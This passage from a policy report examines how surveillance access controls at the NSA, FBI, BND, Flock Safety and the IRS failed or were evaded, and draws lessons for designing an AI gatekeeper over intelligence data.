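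Analysts also broke the rule in manual searches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched the restricted records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers, apparently without realizing they were searching those records. The NSA suspended their access until they had more training. It also changed the search tool so that analysts had to switch on access to the restricted records and acknowledge that they were doing so.

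This did not work well. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched with five more unapproved numbers. Two others used 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently with the new version in place. A full audit then found that three analysts had used another 14, each working at a pair of screens that gave access to restricted and unrestricted records at the same time. People who acknowledge the same warning every day will probably stop reading it.

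### The block of February 2009 and the ways around it

On 20 February 2009 the NSA installed the Emphatic Access Restriction, software that blocked any chaining search starting from an unapproved number and kept automated tools out of the chaining database. The agency likened it to a firewall. Until then, the NSA had relied on analysts to be careful. The agency also withdrew the digital certificate that had let automated tools in, and promised not to reconnect any such tool until its own lawyers and the Justice Department had reviewed it.

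The block also ended a practice the NSA had never fully explained to the court. Analysts had treated approval for one number as covering the other numbers or accounts they had linked to the same person. The new software required separate approval for each.

The court rejected the government's argument that these safeguards made further court action unnecessary. It noted that the previous software fix had failed to prevent hundreds of violations. It also cited a separate case in which the NSA learned in January 2009 that a filter against excessive collection had not worked since the site using it opened in July 2008. The court wrote that it could not accept "the mere introduction of technological remedies" as showing that a problem was solved. It barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence without the court's permission in each case, except when someone's life was in imminent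 danger. It also required a sworn statement that the NSA had tested its technical fixes and shown that they worked.

The June review compared 248 parts of the system with 93 requirements and showed that the court was right to be cautious. The block covered less than its name suggests.

The block did not cover a database of individual calls, held on a separate system, which analysts used to check who had called whom and for how long. Analysts with access could search it for any number, although a pop-up window reminded them not to. The NSA's compliance office had never audited this database before 2009 because it did not know the database existed. Auditors then checked samples of searches going back to 2006, partly using records recovered after a system crash, and found nothing improper.

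In the main database, the block checked only where a chain of calls started. The software did not stop an analyst from following calls beyond the third step, and the NSA was still testing a fix.

Other people could read the results without going through the block. Only 20 analysts in the responsible unit had permission to search the records, but they routinely shared what they found with a counterterrorism workforce of more than a thousand. About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could also open unredacted results in an NSA database. This access began before the court took charge of the programme, and nobody had changed it to fit the court's rules. In the summer of 2008 the NSA disabled the link that these outside analysts used, but anyone who had kept the web address could still get in until June 2009.

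The block also stopped technicians from running legitimate tests. They had been using unapproved numbers, as the court allowed, to check that the system was reading phone companies' data correctly. The NSA was therefore preparing a bypass for them, which was sensible but would also give the agency a tested way to turn off the block for a chosen group.

The review examined 19 automated tools that analysts used with phone records. Engineers in the counterterrorism branch had built seven of them, wholly or partly, to meet changing needs, and had kept limited control over later changes. The NSA reported that these tools could no longer reach the restricted records, apart from exceptions whose names the government has blacked out. The public record therefore does not show whether the block was complete, even for automated tools.

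The review found no single cause for the violations, but mainly blamed the lack of a shared understanding among the people responsible for the NSA's missions, technology, legal advice and oversight. In three years of spot checks, the Justice Department had not found a faulty approval decision. That is encouraging about the human judgement involved, but it also means that a better judge of requests would have prevented very few of these violations. Even an AI gatekeeper that applied the suspicion standard perfectly would have had no effect on the alert list, because the list did not involve approval decisions.

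The NSA also held call records that the block did not cover. emptywheel's *Federated Queries and EO 12333 FISC Workaround* (2013), a post on a blog critical of the NSA, analyses an NSA training document from late 2011 that explains how the block stops searches with unapproved numbers. According to the post, the document also taught analysts to use records collected overseas to share information that the FISC's rules would otherwise have restricted. The overseas records came under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering that operates largely outside the court's supervision. If both collections contained the same call, an analyst could apparently use the overseas copy to avoid the restrictions.

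William Binney, a former NSA official, and some of his former colleagues say that ThinThread, an agency prototype from the late 1990s, encrypted Americans' identities until a court approved their release. They say the NSA dropped this protection after the attacks of September 2001 but kept some of the analytical software. If they are right, ThinThread resembles TIA, whose search tools were kept without the privacy appliance. But these former officials had fallen out with the agency, so their account is much weaker evidence than the court's orders.

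### Deletion and marking at the FBI

Access rules usually include a date by which an agency must delete data, because nobody can misuse deleted data. The FBI must generally remove unreviewed raw Section 702 data five years after the authorisation for collecting it expires, and it uses software to do this. In November 2020, a coding error in an update stopped the software from deleting emails and chats without attachments.

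As a result, the FBI improperly kept 72,391,011 items, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Some came from Section 702 collection authorised in 2015 and 2016, and others from surveillance and searches under individual court orders. FBI staff opened 130,514 of the items, or about one in 555, after the FBI should have deleted them. The FBI sent out information from the items 193 times. It has since deleted all but 380 items, which it was holding for litigation or until it could recall reports based on them.

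The error may have lasted so long partly because an analyst who finds an old email in her search results has little reason to suspect that it should have been deleted. The FISC was discussing the error by September 2024, nearly four years after the update. The public did not learn of it until May 2025, when the ODNI (2025), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, released a redacted copy of the court's September opinion. The ODNI's press release mentioned the FBI's improving record on searches but not the deletion error.

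A smaller FBI problem may be more relevant to the design of an AI gatekeeper. An alert in one FBI system automatically marked certain items as empty, to help staff manage their work. The deletion software could treat any marked item as if a person had reviewed it, which qualified it to be kept longer. Some of the marked items were not empty, including emails with information only in the header and chats that the system misread because a company had changed its format.

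The FBI switched this alert off in October 2024, but it could not work out how much data it had kept too long, because its records did not distinguish automatic markings from manual ones. The court thought the intrusion was probably slight, since items marked as empty contain little data. The same gap in an AI gatekeeper's log would be more serious. If either the system or a supervisor could approve the search for the aid worker's messages, and the log recorded only "approved", an auditor who later found a fault in the model would not know which approvals to re-examine.

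The court's 2025 opinion also describes an NSA system that resembles the old alert list. The system automatically searched Section 702 data with identifiers that the NSA had targeted under Executive Order 12333, without confirming that each search met the three-part standard. The executive order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the statute. When the court asked whether the NSA could suspend these searches, the government said that doing so would "significantly degrade" its intelligence reporting. The government later concluded that the searches were lawful because internal policies kept the NSA's targeting within the statute's narrower definition. The court was not fully convinced and ordered the government to explain further.

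Oversight can also suffer when an agency changes its software. If the NSA discovers that a Section 702 target is in the United States or is an American, it must stop collecting and notify its overseers within five business days. In August 2024 it began moving these notices to a new reporting system. The NSA was late with 63 notices from June to August and 889 from September to November, with an average delay of about 11 business days. The government said the change had delayed the notices but had not led the NSA to collect for longer.

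### Germany's filter for protected communications

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, faces a version of the aid worker problem on a very large scale. Its rules for intercepting foreigners abroad were much looser than those for Germans and people in Germany, so it needed to separate the two groups automatically. Its filters relied on formal signs, such as Germany's country code or an internet address ending in ".de". A German engineer in Cairo with an Egyptian phone and a Gmail account would show neither of these signs.

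Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined these filters in its judgment of 19 May 2020 and accepted that they would miss some protected messages, without requiring the BND to stop intercepting. It required the law to make the BND use the best filtering available and keep improving it, and to make staff delete any protected message they recognised later. The court also struck down the existing rules on a broader ground, holding that the German constitution protects the privacy of foreigners' communications abroad as well.

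This approach is more realistic than assuming a filter catches everything, but it still relies on staff to recognise what the filter missed. If the engineer in Cairo writes in English about pumps, staff may never realise that he is German.

### Typed reasons for licence-plate searches

American police use a gate that is closer to an AI gatekeeper in that it examines what people write when they ask for data. Flock Safety runs a network of cameras that record the licence plates of passing vehicles. According to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026), thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search the data and share it with one another. Officers have traditionally typed a reason for each search, much as the FBI analyst writes down her factual basis.

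In 2025 Flock Safety added a filter that automatically checks the reasons given for searches. The company's *Search Safeguards* (2025) calls it "an automated, always-on layer of protection". Flock Safety told Californian police in an update that the filter blocks searches whose stated reason contains certain words about immigration or reproductive healthcare.

Officers soon learned how to get past the filter. *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, a response from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that the system accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe" as reasons. The filter only checked for forbidden words, so it accepted meaningless answers that didn't contain any. A language model would presumably reject "hehehe", but it could not verify from the text alone that "stolen vehicle" was true, and an officer could type that just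 as easily.

In December 2025 Flock made officers choose an offence type from a menu based on national crime-reporting categories. Flock Safety's *Offense Type Dropdown* says the choice appears in audit records and agencies can include it in the search logs they publish. Have I Been Flocked, a website critical of the company, reported that the options included "City Planning/Traffic Analysis" and that the typed reason had become optional. A menu gives auditors more consistent records and prevents nonsense entries. But an officer who wants to hide the purpose of a search can now pick a plausible answer from a list, without inventing details that a supervisor might check.

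The filter may also make dishonest searches harder to find. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), Berkeley's police discovered in July 2025 that outside agencies had searched the city's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the federal immigration and border agencies. Auditors could find these searches because somebody had typed an honest reason. Once software blocks those words, an officer who still wants the data has a strong incentive to type something else, and auditors will probably find fewer of these searches.

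The board also describes a much larger failure in a city elsewhere in California, caused by data-sharing settings rather than by how officers worded their reasons. A statewide search setting had been on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras since their installation, without the city being told. More than 250 Californian agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. Another setting opened the data to federal agencies, including the Air Force, in violation of state law. The police chief turned off all the cameras on 2 February 2026, and the city council voted unanimously later that month to end the contract. Flock has since told Californian agencies that they can no longer share data with federal or out-of-state agencies, even by mistake.

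A different kind of check, Flock's Audit Assistance, has done better. Introduced in April 2026, it flags unusual patterns for a supervisor, such as an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. According to Kantra (2026), a sheriff in Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with exposing three former deputies accused of tracking people they had personal relationships with. Flock will require all its police customers to use its accountability tools by the end of 2026. WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* links this requirement to a string of arrests and resignations over alleged misuse.

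A pattern of behaviour is harder to fake than a single reason, so checks like this would be a useful addition to an AI gatekeeper. But they work only after the officer has seen the data, and they will tend to miss someone who looks up an ex-wife's car once.

### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

US tax law keeps taxpayers' information confidential, but one exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give another agency a person's address for a criminal investigation. The request must already include the person's name and address. The rule is meant for investigators who know whom they are looking for, and it makes tax records hard to use as a general directory.

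In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a procedure for using this exception in immigration enforcement. That summer, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS automatically compared the requests with its records and returned addresses for roughly 47,000 of them. In February 2026 Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by releasing addresses without making sure that ICE had supplied a proper address. The IRS had disclosed problems with the matching in a court filing earlier that month, about half a year after it sent the data.

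The condition that failed was much simpler than anything in the Section 702 standard. A clerk handling one request would probably have noticed that the address was missing or unusable. The automated process repeated the mistake tens of thousands of times before anyone corrected it, and the correction could not undo the disclosure of the addresses to ICE. The IRS had a reason to explain its matching to a judge because a lawsuit was already under way. Most of the people in a Section 702 database could not bring such a case, because they do not know they are in it.

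### How many failures nobody finds

Case records show that particular gates failed, and often how. They cannot give a failure rate, because they include only the failures that somebody noticed. They may also make careful agencies look worse than careless ones, because an agency that searches for violations has more to report. The NSA's long list of violations in 2009 exists because its director ordered a search for them.

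The NSA's audits give some idea of how much a light check can miss. Before January 2009, the agency looked at samples of searches, or at all the searches from a single day. Its full audit later found the 14 unapproved numbers spread over six days in an 84-day period. An auditor who picked one of the 84 days at random would have had a 7% chance of finding any of them.

An audit is impossible without records. Goitein (2026) pointed out in testimony to Congress for the Brennan Center that the government did not track or audit the FBI's use of one method of searching Section 702 data. As a result, nobody knows how many of those searches broke the rules.

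Planted requests, which the National Research Council suggested as a test of automatic controls, would give a better estimate. If an AI gatekeeper refused all 300 forbidden requests chosen at random from a realistic set, an auditor could be 95% confident that it would wrongly approve no more than about 1% of such requests. But the result would apply only to the gate that the auditor tested. The NSA's compliance office could have sent 300 forbidden numbers to the Emphatic Access Restriction and seen it block every one, without learning anything about the call database that the office did not know existed.

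## How FBI staff searched under Section 702 rules

The FBI repeatedly tightened its rules for searching Section 702 data between 2019 and 2024, while Justice Department lawyers counted violations. The results are something like an observational study of how people behave when an agency makes its access rules stricter. They are messy because no office kept the old rules for comparison, several changes happened at once, and the people who ran the searches also labelled them.

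### The violations of 2017 to early 2022

Early audits found few problems, but from about 2016 the lawyers saw improper queries rise. The FISC's opinions on the period from 2017 to early 2022 describe about 278,000 improper searches. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2025) reports that FBI staff had no specific factual basis for some searches, including those for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 breach of the US Capitol, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress.

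FBI staff had a batch tool that ran many search terms at once on a single justification, so a few bad decisions could produce a very large number of improper queries. One misjudgement about a list of donors led to thousands. Between 2019 and 2021, lawyers traced tens of thousands of violations to batch searches. The total number of violations is therefore a poor guide to how many employees misapplied the rule.

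Many FBI staff misunderstood the search standard. In October 2018 the FISC held that the way they actually ran searches violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court partly blamed the FBI and the Justice Department for not agreeing on what "reasonably likely" to retrieve foreign intelligence meant. Three years later it still called the FBI's reading "unreasonably lenient". An AI gatekeeper trained on the searches that the FBI considered proper in those years would have learned the lenient reading and applied it to everybody.

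From 2018, Congress also required FBI staff to get an order from the FISC before reading some of the Americans' messages they found. The requirement applied when staff had searched solely for evidence of a crime and the criminal investigation was unrelated to national security. By September 2023 the FBI had never asked for such an order, according to PCLOB, although the government had reported a handful of cases that required one. The FBI once reported that it had run no US-person searches solely for evidence of a crime in three months, which the court said "strains credulity". In April 2024 RISAA replaced the court-order requirement with a ban on searches solely for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for litigation.

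The duty depended on the searcher's stated purpose, and much of the ban does too. The FBI's main search system now stops anyone who selects "evidence of a crime only" as the purpose. Auditors have reported no improper searches of this kind since RISAA, but an agent who wants evidence for a fraud case can still select "foreign intelligence" and hope that her written reason is accepted.

### Changing the default

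The FBI had included Section 702 data in searches by default so that staff would not miss a threat. It reversed the default in its two main search systems in June and August 2021, so staff then had to opt in to include the data. Staff ran 3,171,012 US-person queries between January and June 2021 and 223,041 between July and December, a drop of 93%. The FISC, comparing two shorter periods, wrote in April 2022 that the new default was the "only apparent explanation" for the decline.

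The drop had at least two other causes. PCLOB explains that almost all of the first figure came from several large batches run by one user, who was looking for potential American victims of a Russian cyber campaign against infrastructure. The count would have dropped steeply when those searches ended, whatever the default was. In June 2021 the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more queries.

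The year from December 2019 to November 2020 is a better baseline. The FBI used 852,894 US-person query terms in that year, or about 426,000 per half-year. The count for the second half of 2021 was about 48% lower. The true fall may have been larger, because the half-year figures seem to include repeated terms that the annual figure leaves out. By 2022 the annual count was 86% below the 2020 level, but the FBI had also changed other rules by then.

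Searches for foreigners would have been a useful comparison because the new default applied to them but the requirement to give a reason did not. If both kinds of search had fallen by the same proportion, the default would be the likely cause. The FBI told PCLOB that it could not reconstruct the figures because it had shut down a critical system and lost staff.

The default probably had a large effect, because it dealt directly with a known cause of violations. The Inspector General found that it eliminated most of the improper queries by people who had not meant to search Section 702 data. It did not require anyone to judge a searcher's reasons, and an AI gatekeeper would need the same protection against accidental requests.

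### Written reasons and prior approval

The FBI first required staff to give a reason for US-person queries in 2019, after the 2018 ruling. Staff could pick a stock reason from a menu, such as contact with a surveillance target, or type their own. In September 2021 the FISC questioned whether a menu choice counted as a written statement of facts, and that autumn the FBI made everyone type an explanation.

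FBI staff entered their reason for a search after running it. The system hid the messages until they did, but showed them metadata beforehand. Someone who already knows that a search has found six emails between an aid worker and an arms broker can write a much better reason than someone who is guessing. Auditors also found staff using workarounds to open the messages without entering a reason. One employee avoided writing one by labelling a search about a US person as being about a foreigner. In September 2023 the FBI began requiring the reason before the search, which closed the workarounds for opening messages. Mislabelling a search would still work, and would now also avoid the approval requirement.

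The FBI first required prior approval for large batches of searches. In March 2022 it added searches about politicians, journalists, religious organisations and other sensitive subjects. It extended the requirement to all batches in September 2023, and RISAA extended it to every US-person query in April 2024. The law allows a supervisor to approve most of these queries, but the FBI has so far had only lawyers approve them. Its deputy director also approves searches about politicians and the press.

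The table shows the annual counts alongside the main changes. Each counting year runs from December to November.

| Year | US-person query terms | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Stock reasons already in use |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; approval for large batches; typed reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Approval for sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Disciplinary procedure; reason required before the search; approval for all batches |
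| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval and audit of every declared US-person query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No comparable change |

These numbers count distinct search terms, not people or searches. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence explains in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that one American might account for ten terms, including a name, a passport number and several email addresses. A term that staff search for fifty times counts once. The Brennan Center pointed out that the recent counts also leave out searches made with one FBI tool.

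The fall of about 90% in 2024 is hard to attribute to any one rule. RISAA took effect almost five months into that counting year, and the September 2023 changes had only two or three months to affect the previous year's figure. Staff were also getting used to the June 2023 disciplinary procedure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says the low recent numbers are largely due to technical and policy controls, along with "individual caution" about applying RISAA correctly.

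The small rise in 2025 may not mean that investigators had regained their confidence. US-person searches for material that prosecutors might have to disclose in criminal cases rose from 113 to 1,081. If the total includes these searches, they could account for up to half of the increase.

Batch queries give better evidence that requiring approval can improve searches without ending them. Staff ran 673 queries in batches in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025. Since lawyers began having to approve every batch, auditors have found only a few batch queries that broke the rules. A lawyer who reads one justification for 19,000 names has an obvious reason to ask questions, and each refusal can protect thousands of people.

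### What the audits found

Audits suggest that FBI staff became better at applying the standard. Justice Department lawyers found that about 9.4% of the queries they reviewed failed it in 2021, 3.1% in 2022, and less than 1% in the year after RISAA. The FBI's own auditors found that 18% of a sample from 2020–21 failed, compared with 4% of a sample from 2021–22. Some of the drop in the FBI's figures may be due to changes in how its auditors judged queries, because the Justice Department lawyers thought the auditors had learned to apply the standard better between the two audits.

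The trend was less steady in the figures given to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its opinions report failure rates of 1.8% in April 2023, 4.2% in April 2024, 1.1% in September 2024 and 0.9% in March 2025. PCLOB warns against comparing such rates closely, because each round of reviews covers only some field offices for a short time, and one large batch of improper searches can change the result.

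The failures behind the March 2025 figure were unevenly distributed. Lawyers reviewed 19,364 queries across 17 FBI divisions and found that 171 did not meet the standard. One division ran only 396 of the queries (2%) but accounted for 46 of the failures (27%). Its failure rate was 11.6%, compared with about 0.7% for the other divisions combined. An auditor who looked only at the national average would have missed that division's high failure rate.

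Declared US-person queries have rarely failed the standard. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reports that 31 of the 4,732 that lawyers had reviewed by March 2025 failed. The Inspector General reports that 68 of 9,089 failed in the full year after RISAA. Typing errors caused 37 of those failures. In another 13, the user left out a limit that would have kept the search narrow, such as a restriction to one type of case. The other 18, or about one query in 500, lacked a sufficient factual basis.

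This breakdown supports letting a gatekeeper run the search itself. Most of the failures happened after a lawyer had approved a proper request, when someone mistyped the address or forgot the limits. Software that turned the approved request directly into a search could have prevented up to 50 of the 68 failures without making any legal judgement, while better assessment of the reasons for searching could have prevented at most 18.

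The one-in-500 figure probably makes the human judges look somewhat more accurate than they were. Justice Department lawyers cannot log into the FBI's search systems, so they work from FBI logs, the written reason and whatever the FBI sends when they ask for more. They can catch a weak reason fairly reliably, but it is much harder for them to spot a strong reason that is false.

Nobody can tell how often the approvers refuse sensitive searches. Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, told the Inspector General that he had turned down several, sometimes because of how they would look and sometimes because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. The FBI keeps no record of the requests Abbate refused. It rejected a recommendation to start one, saying this would need extra resources without protecting anyone's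 privacy, and the Inspector General replied that a spreadsheet would be enough.

The Inspector General has the better argument, because without a record of refusals, an auditor can't see whether someone resubmitted a rejected request with a more convincing justification, or whether a new deputy director approves requests the last one would have refused. Approved sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested that operational need and greater familiarity with the rules explained the increase, but it had not studied the cause.

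### Searches that nobody declared

RISAA's audit covers every query that the FBI identifies as a US-person query. The person searching makes that identification, which determines both whether the rule applies and whether anyone checks that it was followed. If an analyst marks the aid worker's email address as foreign, the system requires no written reason or approval, and the search is left out of the set that lawyers check in full. Even a perfect review of the declared queries would not find it.

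To find undeclared searches about Americans, auditors have to examine queries that staff marked as not concerning an American, and they check only a sample. The government's report to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in December 2024 listed 2,275 declared US-person queries and 56 that staff had wrongly recorded as not concerning an American. These figures don't give an error rate, because the 56 came only from the queries that auditors checked. Thirty-two of the 56 were searches for material to disclose in criminal cases, so the total is probably less worrying than it looks.

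The Inspector General reports that lawyers reviewed about 11,200 queries marked as not concerning an American and found 66 that did, or 0.6%. One person relying on outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them. In the larger group of reviews, 57 of the 64 mislabelled searches had also gone ahead without the required approval. If that 0.6% rate held generally, every 100,000 searches marked as foreign would include about 600 US-person queries that had not received the full audit.

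A rough calculation suggests that most of the fall in 2024 did not come from staff still searching for Americans but labelling the searches as foreign. The annual count dropped by more than 50,000. At a mislabelling rate of 0.6%, hiding that many would have taken more than eight million searches marked as foreign. At most 2,500 people searched the data in the year after RISAA, so they would have had to run an average of over 3,000 each, which seems very unlikely. Mislabelling had also been far more common earlier, with more than 60,000 wrongly labelled queries found in 2021 alone.

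An AI gatekeeper could help by assessing for itself whether a search term probably belongs to an American. For instance, it could check the address against the case file or find that its owner has a US passport number. It would still make mistakes, so auditors would need to sample both the requests it classified as foreign and those it sent for stricter review.

### Staff who stop searching

The Inspector General concluded that the FBI no longer appears to be running improper searches on Americans on the scale it did a few years earlier, and PCLOB's staff agree that compliance is now high. Both also worry that the rules are discouraging FBI staff from running proper searches. Witnesses described colleagues who were tired of answering auditors' questions and afraid of "FISA jail", their name for losing access to the data. Some staff reportedly feel that "the juice is not worth the squeeze",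 particularly because many searches find nothing.

The evidence that FBI staff are reluctant to run searches is mostly second-hand. None of the interviewees who run queries admitted to being reluctant, though few employees would volunteer that they had avoided a search they should have run. The penalties also look milder than rumoured. The FBI ruled on more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024 and found six employees negligent. All six lost access until they had retrained. But some employees waited months for a decision, and the FBI can suspend their access in the meantime, which may be enough to frighten people who need access to do their work.

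The experience of one mid-sized field office suggests that paperwork need not have this effect. Since June 2023, the office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. Witnesses from the office told the Inspector General that its lawyers could manage the extra work, and that agents and analysts liked the "top cover" the process gave them. But this is only one office, and its staff may run fewer searches than they would without these requirements.

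A missed search can harm the people in the database as well as national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives the example of an innocent woman who shares a name and some travel patterns with a terrorist. A quick search can show that they are different people, so investigators have no reason to look into her further.

Avoiding a search may not protect privacy if staff read the messages by hand instead, as the Justice Department suspects some do. An analyst who searches the broker's emails for the aid worker's address sees only their exchanges. If she reads his whole mailbox to avoid the approval form, she also sees what he wrote to his dentist and his daughter, and her reading does not appear in the audit of US-person queries because she ran no query. An AI gatekeeper would therefore have to control reading as well as searches, or staff could avoid it in the same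 way.

An AI gatekeeper could answer requests quickly and fill in much of the form, which might restore some of the missing searches. It would do less to reduce the fear of discipline, and might increase it, because it could save every clumsy first draft of a request where an auditor could see it. The FBI could reduce that fear by promising not to punish anyone for a request that the gatekeeper refused. But that would also make it safer for staff to keep rewording a bad request until the gatekeeper approved it.

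### Software that coaches the person asking

The FBI's auditors and a contractor have developed a simple tool, the Query Assistant, that advises employees on proposed searches but does not control access to the data. They planned to launch it in August 2025. An employee enters a proposed search with its purpose and justification, and the tool rates the risk of a violation as low, medium or high and explains why. It can recognise identifiers that likely belong to Americans, such as US phone numbers, and compare the proposed search with past violations.

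Some FBI witnesses feared that the tool would discourage searching even more. An analyst who sees "high risk" might give up on a proper search that she only needed to explain better. Almost every witness still wanted somewhere to practise without their mistakes ending up in a report to the court. That is a reasonable request from a new analyst, though people who use a practice system also learn which wording gets a low risk score.

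The developers were also exploring the use of machine learning to help staff write their reasons for searching. This would save time, but it could undo much of the benefit of requiring a reason. Justice Department lawyers think the requirement worked partly because it made people consider the standard before they searched, and someone who clicks to accept a suggested paragraph has much less need to do that. An AI gatekeeper might then be judging prose that another AI had written to satisfy it, and convincing prose would be very weak evidence that the search met the standard. It would do better to check the facts behind the request against FBI records, starting with whether the investigation is open and whether the broker ever wrote to the aid worker.

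## Which machine operations count as a search

The rules on written reasons, approval and audits apply only when an official runs a query. An analyst who retrieves stored messages by typing the aid worker's address into a search box has clearly run one. It is less clear whether clicking on a name in a list counts as a query, or whether software runs one when it sorts messages overnight. Agencies have an incentive to build tools that fall outside the definition, because staff can then use them without writing a reason or waiting for a lawyer. An AI gatekeeper would perform many operations whose status is unclear, and its operator could weaken it just by deciding that some of them are not queries.

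### The NSA's definition of processing

In 2023 the NSA changed its procedures so that "processing" no longer counted as querying. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, quotes the new definition, which covers anything needed to make raw Section 702 data intelligible and any "machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information". An action is not processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if the software produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention, even if nobody looks at it.

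If NSA software labeled each of the arms broker's messages by topic and grouped the people who write to him, that would be processing. The software would go beyond processing if it showed an analyst the aid worker's email or added her to a watchlist on its own.

The statute has no exception for processing, but the FISC decided that the NSA could create one. The court saw retrieval as essential to a query and treated everything from the search term to the retrieved message as a single act. In its view, sorting data does not affect an American's privacy until the information is retrieved or the government uses it. The court did not require a human to read the information for privacy to be at stake. It gave the example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list without human involvement, which obviously harms that person.

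The court also found that processing intrudes on privacy much less than human review does, and may even protect privacy. It took the same view of a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets out of the main collection. Analysts still had to run an ordinary query to see anything in the smaller datasets, which were less likely to contain Americans' information than the data they came from.

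In 2024 the FISC approved a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as it arrives. Analysts choose whether to use the tool when they submit a query, and it returns only information related to their search terms. Although the CIA's procedures had no exception for processing, the court accepted the tool because it retrieved nothing until an analyst ran a proper query.

Both decisions make sense for ordinary indexing. A database has to organise its contents before anyone can search them, and requiring a written reason for every index entry would be absurd. But "identify" and "label" are so broad that they could describe software that detects the language of an email, or a model that reads every email and rates how hostile its author is to the government. The rating would count as processing for as long as it stayed inside the system. The first analyst to run a proper query might then see it, even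 though nobody had to justify creating it.

### A drop-down menu that ran searches

An FBI tool shows how easily a search can be mistaken for another operation. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the tool's "advanced filter function" let staff choose a case file or a target's account from a drop-down menu or with a search bar. It then listed the people who had communicated with the target, and staff could select one to read that person's messages. At least in the drop-down version, it also showed how often each person appeared in the results. An analyst could have opened the arms broker's case, seen that the aid worker's address appeared six times, and clicked on it.

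The Justice Department concluded that each selection ran a query of the raw data, with the selected person's account as the search term, rather than sorting the results of an earlier search. So before selecting an American's account, the analyst should have written down a factual basis and obtained approval, even though she would not have typed the American's name or address.

The department's overseers learned of the tool in August 2024 and reported their conclusion to the court in February 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). They had no historical data showing whether the queries had followed the rules, and were still working with the FBI to determine what records existed. The FBI switched the tool off at their direction. It promised to notify the court if it ever switched the tool back on, and to explain how it would then comply.

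The lack of records did more damage than the original misclassification. A search wrongly marked as foreign still leaves a record that an auditor can sample. The FBI's 2024 count left out searches made with this filter, and the Brennan Center considers the true number of US-person queries that year probably unknowable. The high compliance rates that auditors reported for 2024 therefore cover only the searches that left the usual records. Many users may have thought they were just narrowing a list, since nothing on the screen told them otherwise.

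### The secret ruling of March 2026

In a secret ruling of 17 March 2026, the FISC renewed collection for a year but objected to some of the agencies' tools. Only the ruling's outline is on the official record. A letter from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which Senator Wyden's office published in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, confirms that the Justice Department gave Congress a classified opinion with that date. According to unclassified talking points quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), the court found that the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies".

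The details come from journalists and their unnamed sources. According to The American Prospect (2026), the New York Times reported on 9 April that the agencies would have to re-engineer their filter tools to comply with the rules on searches for Americans. The court reportedly reasoned that an analyst who searches for a foreign target and then narrows the results to one American's messages has in effect run a US-person query. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed this, but one of its sources said the judge had raised concerns about filters at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies.

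The Brennan Center, relying on reports in the Times and the Washington Post, says the FBI had been using a second filter much like the one it switched off, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval. It adds that the NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools. If so, the 2025 counts of US-person queries are incomplete at all three agencies.

The reasoning reported by the Times goes further than the Justice Department's finding about the first filter. The department objected because each selection ran a new query, but under the reported reasoning, narrowing the results of an earlier search can also count as a search. This would close a gap, because an analyst who filters the broker's mail by the aid worker's address ends up with the same messages as one who searched for the address directly. It would not cover an analyst who scrolls through the broker's mail and stops whenever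 she sees the aid worker's name.

The Justice Department appealed in April, according to a source in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). The outcome of the appeal is unclear.

The government has also missed its legal deadline for publishing the opinion. The 180 days allowed by law ran out on 13 September, and almost two weeks later Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the opinion had still not appeared. The Senate committee's leaders had asked for its release by 15 May, so that senators could read it before they debated renewing Section 702, but the administration did not comply. In a June letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator who has long pressed for limits on surveillance, wrote that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans'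 rights. He gave the details in a classified letter that senators could read in a secure office.

Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, then wrote to the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General. *Senators* (2026), from the website VPNLab.io, reports that they demanded an explanation by 6 November, along with the names of the officials responsible for the delay. EPIC had requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October, and sued on 24 November because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had not responded.

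The secrecy is a practical as well as a political problem. Anyone designing an AI gatekeeper for Section 702 data needs to know whether narrowing a list counts as a query, but the best public account of the current rule is a newspaper's summary.

### Searches that the NSA runs automatically

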